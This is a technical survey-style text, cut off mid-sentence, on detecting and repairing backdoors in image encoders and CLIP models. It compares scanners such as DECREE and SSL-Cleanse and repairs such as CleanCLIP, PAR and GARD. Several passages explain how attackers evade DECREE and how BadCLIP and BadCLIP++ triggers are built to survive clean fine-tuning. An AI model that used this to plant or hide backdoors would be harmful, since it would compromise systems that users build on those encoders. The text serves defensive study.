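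$$\frac{\#\{i: y_i\neq t,\ h(x_i)\neq t,\ h(x_i\oplus e)=t\}}{\#\{i: y_i\neq t\}}.$$

Success rate and flip rate can differ widely when there are few classes. On tissue images labeled "tumor" or "no tumor", an older attack had a success rate of 57.0% but a flip rate of only 1.9%.

She doesn't know the target class, so she should calculate the flip rate for every class. She should also record how far overall accuracy falls and whether the errors are concentrated in one class. Repeating these measurements on a classifier built from an encoder she trusts would show how much of the effect comes from the pattern itself, which may cover part of the object or happen to resemble one of the classes.

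The test should start from original photographs, use the same resizing, cropping and class list as the finished product, and include triggers of several sizes and in several positions. It also needs to run after the last round of training and again whenever the weights change. When Jin and colleagues pruned a fine-tuned model, the attack's success rate fell to 20.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 92.9% to 61.7%. Further training on clean data restored the accuracy but raised the attack's success rate to 47.6%.

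A low flip rate is evidence only about the patterns she tried. An encoder that ignores a white square may still respond to a faint pattern across the whole image, and she can't try every possible pattern by hand.

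## Checking an encoder you did not train

The tests a user can run on an encoder she did not train depend on what she has access to. With the weights and a few ordinary images, she can search for a trigger before she builds anything on the encoder. If she can only send in images and read the embeddings, as with an online service, she can still check each image as it arrives. This is easier if she also has access to other encoders she trusts.

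### With the weights: searching for a small pattern

One option is to train a classifier on the encoder and scan it with a tool such as Neural Cleanse. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) tested this on an encoder whose backdoor target was a photograph of the house number "one". Neural Cleanse flagged the house-number classifier (score 2.18, threshold 2) but not the classifiers for STL10 (1.23) or traffic signs (1.49), which had no class for the target. This method also can't be applied when the encoder is used zero-shot, because there is no trained classifier to scan.

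DECREE scans the encoder directly and needs no target or labels. It relies on the fact that BadEncoder makes the embeddings of triggered images cluster together. In a clean encoder, adding the trigger raised the average similarity between random images only from 0.22 to 0.29.

DECREE therefore searches for the smallest pattern that makes unrelated images embed alike. The pattern consists of a picture $t$ and a mask $a$, which sets how far the picture replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). An image $x_p$ with the pattern on it is

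$$x'_p=(1-a)\odot x_p+a\odot t,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. For a batch of $N$ images and an encoder $f$, the search solves

$$\min_{a,t}\ \sum_{i,j}a_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x'_p),f(x'_q)\big)>0.99.$$

The formula Feng and colleagues printed minimises the unchanged part of the image, which must be a mistake. Jin and colleagues minimised the changed part instead when they reimplemented the method.

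In its last step, DECREE divides the size of the mask by the size of the image and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. On small encoders the check took 15 to 20 seconds, and 50 images gave almost the same result as 1,000. The images don't have to come from the encoder's training data.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders, of which 333 had backdoors. It flagged 330 of those and 2 of the 111 clean ones, an accuracy of 98.9%. The three it missed were CLIP models whose backdoors targeted a set of captions instead of one image, which leaves the triggered embeddings less concentrated.

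The test conditions were favourable. For attacks with an image as the target, the researchers kept only encoders on which the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time, and the trigger in the main test was always a white square. All the encoders were ResNets, so the threshold of 0.1 may not suit a vision transformer. The clean CLIP encoders also seem to be fine-tuned versions of one downloaded model, so the results are weak evidence about false alarms on other people's models.

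### How an attacker gets past DECREE

An attacker who knows about DECREE can add a term to the training loss that makes triggered images less similar to one another. Feng and colleagues tried this with different weights on the term.

| Weight on the extra term | Attack success | Size of recovered pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 0.084 |
| 1 | 69.9% | 0.140 |
| 2 | 31.0% | 0.276 |

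This attacker has to accept a success rate about 30 percentage points lower to get above 0.1. DRUPE, which spreads triggered embeddings out more carefully, loses only one or two points, so the trade-off in the table is a weakness of the first attack.

The search can also miss backdoors planted by poisoning the training images. For CTRL's faint pattern and Saha and colleagues' patch attack, it recovered patterns of size about 0.23. The patch attack succeeded on fewer than 10% of images in this test, so missing it matters less. The search would probably also miss a backdoor like Jin and colleagues', which stays suppressed until the user fine-tunes the encoder, because the trigger has little effect before then.

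A negative result from DECREE means that its search found no small, fixed pattern that makes almost all images embed alike. This is useful evidence against an ordinary BadEncoder attack but weak evidence against the other attacks.

### With more clean images: one search per group

*SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) scans for encoders trained on poisoned images. It looks for a pattern that moves images' embeddings into one particular group, rather than one that makes all embeddings nearly identical. The user embeds a sample of unlabelled images and sorts the embeddings into clusters, which stand in for the missing class labels. For each cluster, SSL-Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that gives other images embeddings like those in the cluster. It runs one search for a pattern that covers a small area, like a patch, and another for a pattern with low overall strength, like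 CTRL's trigger.

In a backdoored encoder, one cluster should be unusually easy to reach. If $s_i$ is the size of the pattern for cluster $i$, its outlier score is

$$M_i=\frac{|s_i-\mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\mathrm{median}(|s-\mathrm{median}(s)|)}.$$

SSL-Cleanse flags the encoder if an unusually small pattern scores above 2. Suppose the pattern sizes for five clusters are 10, 40, 42, 44 and 46. The median is 42 and the median distance from it is 2, so the first cluster scores $32/2.97=10.8$. None of the others scores above 1.4.

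Zheng and colleagues tested 1,200 ResNet-18 encoders, half of them backdoored with patch poisoning or CTRL. They reported that SSL-Cleanse flagged 450 of the 600 backdoored encoders (75%) and 74 of the 600 clean ones (12.3%). They also reported that DECREE's accuracy on such attacks was about 50%, which is chance level. SSL-Cleanse's false alarm rate was higher on ImageNet-100 (15.3%) than on CIFAR10 (9.3%), perhaps because more clusters give more chances for an outlier.

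Detection accuracy depends heavily on the number of clusters. An older method for choosing that number found 20 clusters in ImageNet-100 instead of 100, which lowered accuracy by 30 points to about 50%.

The sample must also include images of the target class. Zheng and colleagues drew their sample from the encoder's training set, so the target class was always present. A user who samples her own product photographs may have no cluster for that class. A search for one fixed pattern could also miss a trigger that differs from image to image, such as INACTIVE's, though Zheng and colleagues didn't test this.

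A negative result from SSL-Cleanse is weaker evidence than one from DECREE, because SSL-Cleanse missed a quarter of the backdoors it was designed to find. When it does flag an encoder, the patterns it recovers are useful for repair. Training the encoders to ignore these patterns cut attack success from between 32% and 82% to below 2% and lowered accuracy by about one point.

### What the result of a scan is worth

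The share of encoders on a download site that have a backdoor is unknown. If it were 1%, then at the error rates that Feng and colleagues measured, an encoder flagged by DECREE would have a 36% chance of being backdoored, and one flagged by SSL-Cleanse would have only a 6% chance. A flag is a reason to look at the recovered pattern and try it on new images, but it is not enough evidence to accuse anyone.

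A clean DECREE scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.01% if attackers use only the kinds of attack it was tested on. If half of all backdoors are of kinds DECREE can't detect, the chance after a clean scan is still 0.5%. The real share of undetectable backdoors is unknown, and it affects the result far more than whether DECREE's measured accuracy is 95% or 99%.

Running both scans helps, but their results aren't independent evidence because both look for a fixed pattern. A clean result also applies only to the encoder. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) argues that existing detectors would miss a backdoor in a learned prompt, because such a backdoor works through the text embeddings and leaves the image embedding largely unaffected.

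### With only the embeddings: checking each image

A run-time check looks for signs that the image in front of it has activated a backdoor. *DeDe* (2024) does this by trying to reconstruct the image from its embedding. The user trains a decoder $g$ on clean images while the encoder stays fixed. The decoder gets the embedding $z$ and the visible part of a partly hidden image, and has to fill in the rest. Its error on an image $x$ is

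$$\mathbb{E}_M\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\left\|M\odot\big(x-g(x_{\text{visible}},z)\big)\right\|^2\right],$$

where $M$ marks the hidden pixels and $\mathbb{E}_M$ is the average over random choices of them. If a trigger gives a stop sign the embedding of a speed-limit sign, the decoder gets the wrong description and should fill in the hidden parts badly. A large error is therefore suspicious.

An unfamiliar image can also cause a large reconstruction error. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) points out that DeDe depends heavily on how closely the decoder's training images resemble the encoder's. An attacker could also try to keep enough of the original content in the embedding for a good reconstruction. A small error suggests only that the embedding fits this one image.

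BDetCLIP checks images at run time for CLIP models. It needs the text encoder as well, so it can't check an image encoder alone. It compares an image's similarity to prompts that describe a class properly with its similarity to prompts in which the description is altered. A clean image's similarity should change noticeably between the two, because its embedding reflects what the image shows. The embedding of a triggered image reflects mostly the trigger, so its similarity should change much less. BDetCLIP may miss an attack that places the embeddings of triggered images among those of real pictures of the target, since their similarity may then change as it does for the real pictures. A normal result is therefore evidence only about the image and prompts tested.

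With any run-time check, a month without alarms may simply mean that nobody sent the trigger.

### With other trusted encoders

Capable encoders tend to represent the same images as similar, even when different groups trained them by different methods. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that this agreement grows as models improve, because they all represent the same world. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found substantial agreement among eight models on ImageNet, but almost none among untrained networks with the same architectures.

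A backdoor in one encoder should break its agreement with other encoders about which images are similar. The suspect encoder places an image of a stop sign with the trigger among speed-limit signs, while encoders without the backdoor still place it among stop signs.

The embeddings can't be compared directly, because each encoder has its own coordinates. Chen and colleagues therefore train an additional network on clean, unlabelled images. It takes the suspect encoder's embedding and those of $K$ trusted encoders, the references, and converts them into vectors $h_s$ and $h_1,\ldots,h_K$ in a shared space. The energy score is

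$$E=-\alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{sim}(h_s,h_k)-\beta,$$

where training sets $\beta$ and the positive number $\alpha$. Low energy means that the embeddings fit together. During training, the network sees sets of embeddings from a single image and sets that mix different images, and it learns to tell them apart. Its estimate of the probability that a set belongs together is $1/(1+e^{E})$.

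For example, with $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=-5$, an average similarity of 0.85 between the suspect's vector and the references' vectors gives an energy of −3.5 and a probability of 97%. If a trigger lowers the similarity to 0.15, the energy rises to 3.5 and the probability falls to 3%.

Chen and colleagues prove that, if the network has learned the ideal score, the average energy gap between mixed and matching sets is at least as large as the information that the suspect and reference embeddings share. But the mixed sets in the proof contain embeddings of other clean images chosen at random. An attacker chooses where the triggered images go, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the method will detect them.

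### Detecting and correcting triggered images

The main experiments used DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP2, a model trained on image-text pairs, as references. Chen and colleagues attacked an image-only encoder in seven ways and CLIP in two. The table gives the average AUC for telling triggered images from clean ones. Decomp and Beatrix are earlier detectors that examine a network's internal activations. Huang and colleagues built the outlier filter for CLIP's training data.

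| Check | Image-only encoder | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| DeDe | 78% | 69% |
| Decomp | 99% | 72% |
| Beatrix | 97% | 59% |
| Outlier filter | 31% | 100% |
| Platonic defence | 94% | 95% |

The Platonic defence was the only detector that did well on both kinds of encoder, though it was not the best on either. The outlier filter did worse than guessing on the image-only encoder, where it tended to rate triggered images as less suspicious than clean ones. This fits the idea that triggered images stand apart in CLIP but form a dense cluster in image-only encoders.

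Detection only lets the user reject a suspect image. Chen and colleagues also trained a second network to correct the image's embedding. The network learns to recover a clean embedding from a noisy copy using the references, and at run time it moves the suspect embedding towards one consistent with them. On the image-only encoder, average attack success fell from 99.2% to 3.4%, and accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.6% to 66.5%. Noisy Alignment, an attack designed by some of the same researchers, was the hardest to correct and still succeeded about 18% of the time. On CLIP, attack success fell to zero and accuracy on triggered images reached 54.8%.

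Attempts to correct embeddings with DeDe's decoder stopped a BadEncoder attack only when they also ruined the encoder. Accuracy on triggered images never rose above 0.2%, because a poor reconstruction indicates that an embedding is wrong but not what the correct embedding is.

Some of the corrected accuracy probably comes from the references. The backdoored CLIP models classified about half of the clean images correctly in a test on 1,000 images, while the corrected embeddings averaged 64% in the main experiments. A user with two trusted encoders of this quality might do better to use one of them instead of the suspect one. The defence makes more sense if she has already built a system around the suspect encoder or needs something that the trusted ones can't do.

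### If the references are poisoned too

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker also corrupts the references. They used four: DINOv2, SigLIP2, AIMv2 and VLM2Vec.

| Corrupted references | Accuracy on triggered images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0% |
| One, other than SigLIP2 | 58.9–59.9% | 0% |
| SigLIP2 only | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| Two, without SigLIP2 | 49.1–52.8% | 0–0.5% |
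| SigLIP2 and one other | 4.1–7.3% | 46.2–78.2% |
| All three others | 34.3% | 3.9% |
| SigLIP2 and two others | 0.3–0.4% | 67.9–96.0% |
| All four | 0% | 100% |

Which references are clean matters more than how many. Corrupting SigLIP2 alone did more damage than corrupting the other three together, so the correcting network evidently relies on it most. In the main experiments, SigLIP2 was one of only two references.

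An attacker may not need to break into several encoders to achieve this. If different groups train on the same poisoned web pages, their encoders could learn the same trigger and give the same wrong answer. The birthday-cake pattern worked on two separately trained models, which suggests this may be possible. Nobody seems to have tested the Platonic defence on encoders that learned the same trigger from shared data.

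Low energy therefore means the suspect encoder agrees with these references about this image. Low energy is evidence against a backdoor only to the extent that the references don't share that backdoor. High energy isn't proof of a backdoor, because adversarial examples can also raise it.

### A short decision procedure

1. If an encoder from a source you trust does the job, use that one. Compare the file's hash with the one the provider published.
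2. If you have the weights, run DECREE. Run it on a trusted encoder of the same architecture as well, because the threshold of 0.1 comes from tests on ResNets. If you have enough varied images to form sensible clusters, add SSL-Cleanse.
3. If a scan flags the encoder, put the recovered pattern on new images and see whether your classifier changes its answers. Don't deploy the encoder until you can explain the result.
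4. If the scans find nothing but strangers can submit images, add a run-time check. With trusted encoders available, choose references trained on data that overlaps as little as possible with the suspect's. Measure false alarms on your own clean images before setting a threshold.
5. Scan again after fine-tuning, and test any prompt or add-on separately.
6. Record which triggers the checks could have found. "No small fixed patch found" is a result that the next user can rely on, while "no backdoor" is not.

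## Repairing a CLIP model that may be poisoned

If a scan flags a CLIP model, or its owner distrusts it for another reason, training a new one from scratch is usually too expensive. She can instead try to fine-tune the model so that the trigger stops working but the model stays useful. She doesn't know the trigger or the target, and she has perhaps 100,000 clean image-text pairs, compared with the 400 million used to train the original CLIP.

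Without the trigger, she can't measure whether the repair has worked. She has to rely on experiments in which researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so it matters how closely those backdoors resemble the one her model may have.

### CleanCLIP

Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) found in *CleanCLIP* that the obvious repair, continuing CLIP training on clean pairs, did not remove a patch backdoor. They trained ResNet-50 models on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs and "banana" as the target, then fine-tuned them on 100,000 clean pairs for ten epochs. The trigger still worked on 99.8% of images. The clean images don't contain the trigger, so training on them hardly changes how the encoder responds to it.

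CleanCLIP adds a separate contrastive task for each encoder:

1. Take a batch of $N$ clean pairs and compute the image embeddings $u_i$ and caption embeddings $v_i$, all scaled to length 1.
2. Distort each image heavily and alter the words of each caption. Call the embeddings of these copies $\tilde{u}_i$ and $\tilde{v}_i$.
3. Train the image encoder to match each image with its own distorted copy, and the text encoder to match each caption with its own altered copy:

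$$L_{\text{self}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot\tilde{u}_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(u_i\cdot\tilde{u}_j/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot\tilde{v}_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(v_i\cdot\tilde{v}_j/\tau)}\right].$$

4. Add the usual CLIP loss on the same batch, so that the total is $\lambda_1L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{self}}$, with both weights normally set to 1.

A backdoor in CLIP links a trigger in the image to words in a caption. The added loss terms are computed on images alone or captions alone, so they reorganise each encoder's embeddings without using that link. The CLIP loss keeps ordinary images matched with their captions.

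Both losses are necessary. With the self-supervised loss alone, the attack success rate fell below 1% for four kinds of trigger, but zero-shot accuracy also fell, from about 19% to between 11% and 13%. With both losses, accuracy stayed at 18% to 19%, and the attacks succeeded on 0.1% to 11.1% of images. The average cosine similarity between an image and its triggered copy rose from 0.19 to about 0.72, compared with 0.80 in a model that had never been poisoned.

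The amount of clean data matters most for visible patches. With 10,000 clean pairs, the patch still succeeded 53% of the time, while the success rate of slight warping had already fallen to 0.2%. The source of the data matters too. With 100,000 pairs from other caption datasets, the patch succeeded 29.3% of the time with one dataset and 2.5% with the other, and accuracy fell to about 15% with both.

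Bansal and colleagues also repaired a much better model, OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP, which they had poisoned by fine-tuning. With 250,000 clean pairs, CleanCLIP reduced attack success from 94.6% to 17%, while accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%. An attacker who can submit many images could still use a backdoor that works 17% of the time.

An attacker may need very little poison. In a side experiment, Bansal and colleagues poisoned only 75 pairs in CC3M, or 0.0025%, and the patch worked on 95.3% of images before repair. Carlini and Terzis had found only a weak backdoor with the same number of poisoned pairs. The difference may be due to Bansal and colleagues using template captions and training for 64 epochs instead of 30.

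### If pretraining already used the added loss

The self-supervised loss is much less reliable at preventing a backdoor than at removing one. When Bansal and colleagues included it in pretraining on the poisoned data, three of the four attacks still succeeded between 88% and 99% of the time, while the clean-label attack failed.

A model can therefore learn a backdoor while lowering the same loss that CleanCLIP uses. Both parts of that loss may then already be low before fine-tuning starts, which would leave little to correct. CleanCLIP's good repair results are for models pretrained with the CLIP loss alone. Some CLIP variants, such as SLIP, add a self-supervised loss during pretraining, so an owner should find out how her model was trained before relying on CleanCLIP's published success rates.

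### Stripes instead of noise

Singh, Croce and Hein, in *Perturb and Recover*, suggest a different explanation for CleanCLIP's success. Its heavy distortions may include something similar to the triggers researchers usually test it with, which are patches or overlays of random noise. An encoder that learns to ignore the distortions would then also learn to ignore the trigger.

To test this, they replaced the noise patch with coloured stripes and the noise overlay with the word "Watermarked". After CleanCLIP, the stripes still worked on 62.3% of images and the text on 42.4%, compared with 14.2% and 19.5% for the noise versions. Giving the self-supervised loss more weight barely reduced the stripes' success rate, even when it began to lower accuracy. This suggests that training the encoders separately is not enough to break the link.

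When they added stripes to CleanCLIP's distortions, it could remove the backdoor triggered by a striped overlay but still not the one triggered by text. This supports their explanation. It also means that an owner who doesn't know what the trigger looks like may not know which distortions to add.

### Perturb and Recover

Their own repair, PAR, pushes the model away from its poisoned state and uses the CLIP loss to keep it working. Let $u_i^P$ be the poisoned model's embedding of image $i$ and $u_i$ its current embedding. The average squared distance between them is

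$$S_{\text{image}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|u_i-u_i^P\|^2=2-\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i\cdot u_i^P,$$

and $S_{\text{text}}$ is the same for captions. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{CLIP}}-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(S_{\text{image}}+S_{\text{text}}\right),$$

but drops either distance from the formula once it exceeds 2.15. At that point, the average cosine similarity between old and new embeddings is $(2-2.15)/2=-0.075$, so a typical embedding is roughly at right angles to its old position. The model can still work because the CLIP loss depends only on similarities between images and captions, not on where they lie. Anything built on the old embeddings, such as a linear probe or a search index, would have to be rebuilt.

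This loss doesn't guarantee that the backdoor disappears, so the case for PAR depends on experiments. Applying the same rotation to all image and text embeddings would increase both distances without changing the similarity between any image and caption, and the backdoor would survive.

Singh and colleagues set the threshold so that PAR and CleanCLIP both lowered the striped-patch model's clean accuracy from 57.6% to about 53%. After PAR, the attack success rate was 6.3% for the noise patch and zero for the noise overlay, but 42.4% for the stripes and 18.1% for the text. PAR uses mild random noise as one of its distortions, so its effectiveness may depend somewhat on the type of trigger too.

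PAR's threshold controls the trade-off between accuracy and backdoor removal. At some settings, PAR completely removed the stripe backdoor from a ResNet-50, even with synthetic image-text pairs in place of real ones. This is useful to an owner who can't find data she trusts but does trust the image generator.

### BadCLIP fits the trigger to the model

Striped triggers survive CleanCLIP because they differ from the distortions it uses. BadCLIP, an attack that Liang and colleagues published in 2024, is designed to survive clean training itself. (A different attack on learned prompts has the same name.) The attacker starts with a clean CLIP model and keeps its weights fixed while optimising a patch, so that images with the patch lie close to both captions about the target and real photographs of the target in the existing embedding space. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on poisoned pairs.

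Even before poisoning, the model embeds the trigger fairly close to "banana", so planting the backdoor takes only small changes to the weights and a repair has less to undo. The backdoor also relies on some of the features the model uses to recognise real bananas. Fine-tuning on clean data tends to preserve those features, because the data contains correctly captioned bananas. An ordinary patch has only an arbitrary link to bananas, which clean training does not reinforce.

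In the BadCLIP++ paper, Liang and colleagues compared an ordinary patch trigger with BadCLIP's, which is fitted to the model, on OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP. CleanCLIP cut the ordinary patch's success rate from 97.0% to 17.1%, but it cut BadCLIP's only from 98.8% to 89.6%. CleanerCLIP, a later variant that alters the captions more selectively, cut BadCLIP's rate to 1.6%, so a trigger fitted to the model doesn't survive every repair.

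The same paper offers evidence on why a linear probe can resist a backdoor that fools a zero-shot classifier. On ImageNet, the ordinary patch fooled the probe on only 0.2% of images, while BadCLIP fooled it on 76%. This fits the idea that ordinary poisoned captions move triggered images towards text about the target, while BadCLIP also moves them towards photographs. That can't be the whole explanation, because BadEncoder also uses a photograph as its target and fooled the probe on only 1.4% of images in this test.

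### InverTune reconstructs the trigger

Another approach is to work out what the backdoor does and then remove that behaviour. Sun, Li and colleagues, in *InverTune*, presented such a method at the 2026 NDSS security conference. It has three steps:

1. **Find the target.** Optimise a single pattern that makes the model misread many different images. In a backdoored model, such a pattern tends to send images to the attacker's target, so the most common wrong answer is probably the target.
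2. **Reconstruct a trigger.** Search for a small pattern that moves images towards the text for that target, while changing their appearance and their other features as little as possible.
3. **Repair the affected neurons.** Compare the network's activations with and without the reconstructed trigger, and find the neurons that respond most. Fine-tune only those, so that they respond alike in both cases, while keeping the model's image-text similarities close to what they were.

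Sun and colleagues report that this cut BadCLIP's success rate from 98.4% to 0.5% with a tenth of the clean data that earlier repairs used.

The first step is the weak point, because if it identifies the wrong target, the later steps work on the wrong behaviour. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed this in *GARD* with a BadCLIP model whose target was "banana". With the original patch as the trigger, InverTune's pattern sent 76% of images to "banana", the correct target. When they kept the target but used a faint pattern spread over the whole image as the trigger, InverTune's pattern sent 73% of images to "screen".

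### GARD and a comparison on the same models

GARD, the repair that Wang and colleagues propose, searches for two changes to each clean image that move its embedding as far as possible: a faint change across the whole image and a patch of 32 × 32 pixels. It then trains the encoder to give both altered images the same embedding as the original, with the CLIP loss added to preserve accuracy. GARD doesn't try to identify the attacker's target, and the patch doesn't have to match the trigger. In a BadCLIP model with a 16 × 16 trigger in the corner, a larger patch in the centre still raised the probability of the target more than that of any other class.

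Wang and colleagues also ran the other repairs on the same poisoned models. They used 500,000 pairs from CC3M for CleanCLIP and PAR, 50,000 ImageNet images for InverTune and 20,000 for GARD. The first six rows below come from their tests. The BadVision attack alters the encoder and uses a faint trigger across the whole image. Each cell gives attack success, then clean zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent.

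| Attack and encoder | Before | CleanCLIP | PAR | InverTune | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, ViT-B/32 | 99.9 / 60.0 | 31.5 / 54.9 | 41.2 / 54.7 | 6.1 / 57.3 | 0.1 / 59.4 |
| Patch, ResNet-50 | 99.5 / 58.9 | 22.0 / 52.7 | 1.0 / 49.0 | 5.6 / 51.3 | 0.1 / 53.4 |
| BadCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 99.9 / 60.6 | 77.5 / 54.8 | 19.6 / 53.7 | 4.7 / 58.0 | 0.8 / 61.0 |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 99.4 / 58.4 | 20.0 / 52.4 | 2.5 / 50.5 | 6.1 / 54.7 | 0.0 / 54.9 |
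| BadVision, ViT-B/32 | 99.6 / 61.3 | 18.4 / 55.0 | 11.8 / 51.9 | 55.7 / 57.2 | 0.6 / 60.4 |
| BadVision, ResNet-50 | 84.7 / 51.2 | 28.7 / 52.8 | 2.1 / 49.7 | 33.5 / 51.8 | 0.1 / 54.0 |
| Patch, ResNet-50 (Bansal and colleagues) | 94.6 / 58.4 | 17 / 57 | – | – | – |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 (Liang and colleagues) | 98.8 / 58.6 | 89.6 / 54.0 | – | – | – |
| BadCLIP++, ResNet-50 (Liang and colleagues) | 100.0 / 58.9 | 100.0 / 54.5 | – | – | – |

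The results differ most for BadCLIP on a ResNet-50. After CleanCLIP, BadCLIP succeeded 20.0% of the time in one test and 89.6% in the other, although both nominally used the same encoder, attack and repair. The training settings, clean data or optimised triggers must have differed enough to change the result. An owner therefore can't treat any of these figures as a fixed property of a repair method.

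PAR's results depend strongly on the encoder. After repair, the attack success rate was at most 2.5% in the ResNet-50 rows but between 11.8% and 41.2% in the ViT-B/32 rows.

GARD left the lowest attack success in all six rows of Wang and colleagues' table, but they designed it themselves. Its clean accuracy is also somewhat inflated, because it trains on ImageNet images and is tested on ImageNet classes. Fine-tuning on the same 20,000 images with the CLIP loss alone raised the BadCLIP model's accuracy from 60.6% to 62.7% without removing the backdoor. InverTune has the same advantage over CleanCLIP and PAR.

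When Wang and colleagues gave every method those 20,000 images, BadCLIP's success rate on ViT-B/32 was still 99.9% after either CleanCLIP or PAR, compared with 4.2% after InverTune. This is a harsh test for CleanCLIP and PAR, which were designed for larger sets of captioned images, but it matters to an owner who has only a small set. GARD also needs a reasonable amount of data. BadVision's success rate was 87.6% after GARD used 1,000 images and 15.9% after it used 10,000.

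Wang and colleagues also designed two attacks against GARD itself. In one, the attacker repeatedly applied GARD to a copy of the model during training and optimised the backdoor to survive it. In the other, the attacker trained the model to react less to the changes that GARD searches for. GARD still reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in all four tests. Other researchers may find stronger attacks, since a defence's designers rarely devise the strongest ones.

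### What BadCLIP++ survives

In the abstract of the 2026 paper, Liang and colleagues write that BadCLIP++ keeps a success rate above 99.90% under nineteen defences. Their own results don't support this. Only eight of the nineteen are repairs or training methods that leave a model whose attack success they could measure:

- Ordinary fine-tuning, CleanCLIP and TSC, another fine-tuning repair, left at least 99.98%.
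- CleanerCLIP left 96.3%.
- Among methods that defend during training, Anti-Backdoor Learning left 99.9%, an unlearning method called UBT 98.7%, and RoCLIP 97.1%.
- SafeCLIP left 0.4%, but clean accuracy fell to 15.2%. It was only 20.9% even when there was no attack.

The other eleven defenses flag suspicious models, training pairs or inputs. BadCLIP++ often evades them, but evading detection does not show that it survives repair. Only four of the nineteen defenses are fine-tuning repairs, and PAR, InverTune and GARD are not among them. Wang and colleagues did not test BadCLIP++ either, so its resistance to these newer repairs is unknown.

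The attack is still serious. It uses a patch that looks like a QR code and blends a phrase about the target into the original caption instead of replacing it. It also gathers triggered images into a tight cluster near real pictures of the target. An attacker who controls training adds a loss that keeps poisoned images close to their captions, and a penalty on changing weights that matter for ordinary images.

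Without those two additions, which require control of training, the success rate after CleanCLIP was 81.1%, compared with 99.98% for the full attack. An attacker who can only supply poisoned data is therefore less dangerous than the higher figure suggests, though 81.1% is still a high success rate.

Liang and colleagues also offer a proof that clean fine-tuning need not weaken the backdoor. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the loss on triggered images, which is low when the backdoor works. For one step of clean fine-tuning with step size $\eta$, they show that

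$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}}\leq-\eta\,g_{\text{bd}}\cdot g_{\text{clean}}+\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\eta^2\|g_{\text{clean}}\|^2,$$

where $g_{\text{bd}}$ and $g_{\text{clean}}$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss, and $\kappa$ limits how sharply the backdoor loss can curve. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the first term is negative and outweighs the second for small enough steps. A step that improves the model on clean data then also strengthens the backdoor, or at least does not weaken it.

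The proof applies to small steps with the CLIP loss that stay near the poisoned weights. PAR is designed to move the embeddings a long way, and InverTune and GARD train on other losses, so the proof is little help in predicting whether these methods would work.

### When to discard the model

In the tests on OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP, repair often lowered accuracy by four to ten percentage points, and the owner still couldn't be sure that the backdoor was gone. This is another reason to switch to a trusted model if one is available.

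She should also discard the model if she suspects the provider. Someone who controlled the training could have built the backdoor to survive repair, as BadCLIP++ does against the four fine-tuning methods in its tests. Repair makes more sense if she is worried about poisoned web data and the attacker took no part in training.

The cost of a single failure matters as well. Suppose a repair leaves a success rate of 5%, and an attacker can submit 20 different images. If each has an independent 5% chance, at least one works with a probability of

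$$1-0.95^{20}\approx64\%.$$

That may be tolerable for sorting holiday photographs but not for a filter that has to stop every prohibited image.

An owner who needs the model for only one classification task, and has enough labelled images, can instead fine-tune the image encoder on those images. Bansal and colleagues did this with 50,000 labelled ImageNet images, which cut the success rate of all four of their attacks to 0.2% or less. They did not test BadCLIP this way, and some backdoors survive such training or grow stronger. Fine-tuning also turns the model into a classifier for fixed classes, so the owner loses CLIP's main advantage, the ability to classify images into new classes without further training.

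If she attempts a repair, she can test her procedure on a copy of the model. She plants backdoors in the copy, with triggers that include a striped patch, a faint pattern across the whole image and one fitted to the model, and then repairs it with the data and settings she would use on the original. If any of the backdoors survives, she should not trust the procedure on the original. If all of them disappear, the procedure can remove those backdoors from this architecture, but an unknown one in the original may still be harder to remove.

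A clean scan after the repair adds little assurance against the strongest attacks. DECREE flagged only 10% of models backdoored with BadCLIP++, even before any repair.

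## Backdoors planted through learned prompts and small add-on modules

A classifier built on a clean CLIP model can still contain a backdoor. Many users adapt CLIP to their own task, often by keeping its weights fixed and training a small extra part, which takes little data and computing power. Whoever supplies that part can put a backdoor in it.

### Adapting CLIP without changing its weights

In zero-shot use, CLIP's text encoder receives a phrase such as "a photo of a stop sign", with the words turned into vectors of 512 numbers. The CoOp method keeps the class name but replaces "a photo of a" with a few vectors trained on labelled images. These vectors, called the context, are the same for every image. Four such vectors contain 2,048 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes.

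A fixed context often works badly on classes that were not in its training data. CoCoOp, a later method, therefore uses a small network to compute a new context from each image's embedding, so the class descriptions vary slightly from image to image.

Other methods work on the image side. A visual prompt is a learned pattern of pixels, often a border, that the user adds to every image. A border 30 pixels wide on a 224 × 224 image has 69,840 adjustable numbers, about 280 kilobytes. Visual prompt tuning instead gives a vision transformer learned vectors, called tokens, alongside those it computes from the image.

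Adapters are small trained layers inserted between the model's own. LoRA keeps a weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and learns a correction to it, so that the model uses

$$W_0+BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) uses $r=16$ for four matrices in each layer of CLIP's image encoder. In ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers and matrices of 768 × 768, that makes

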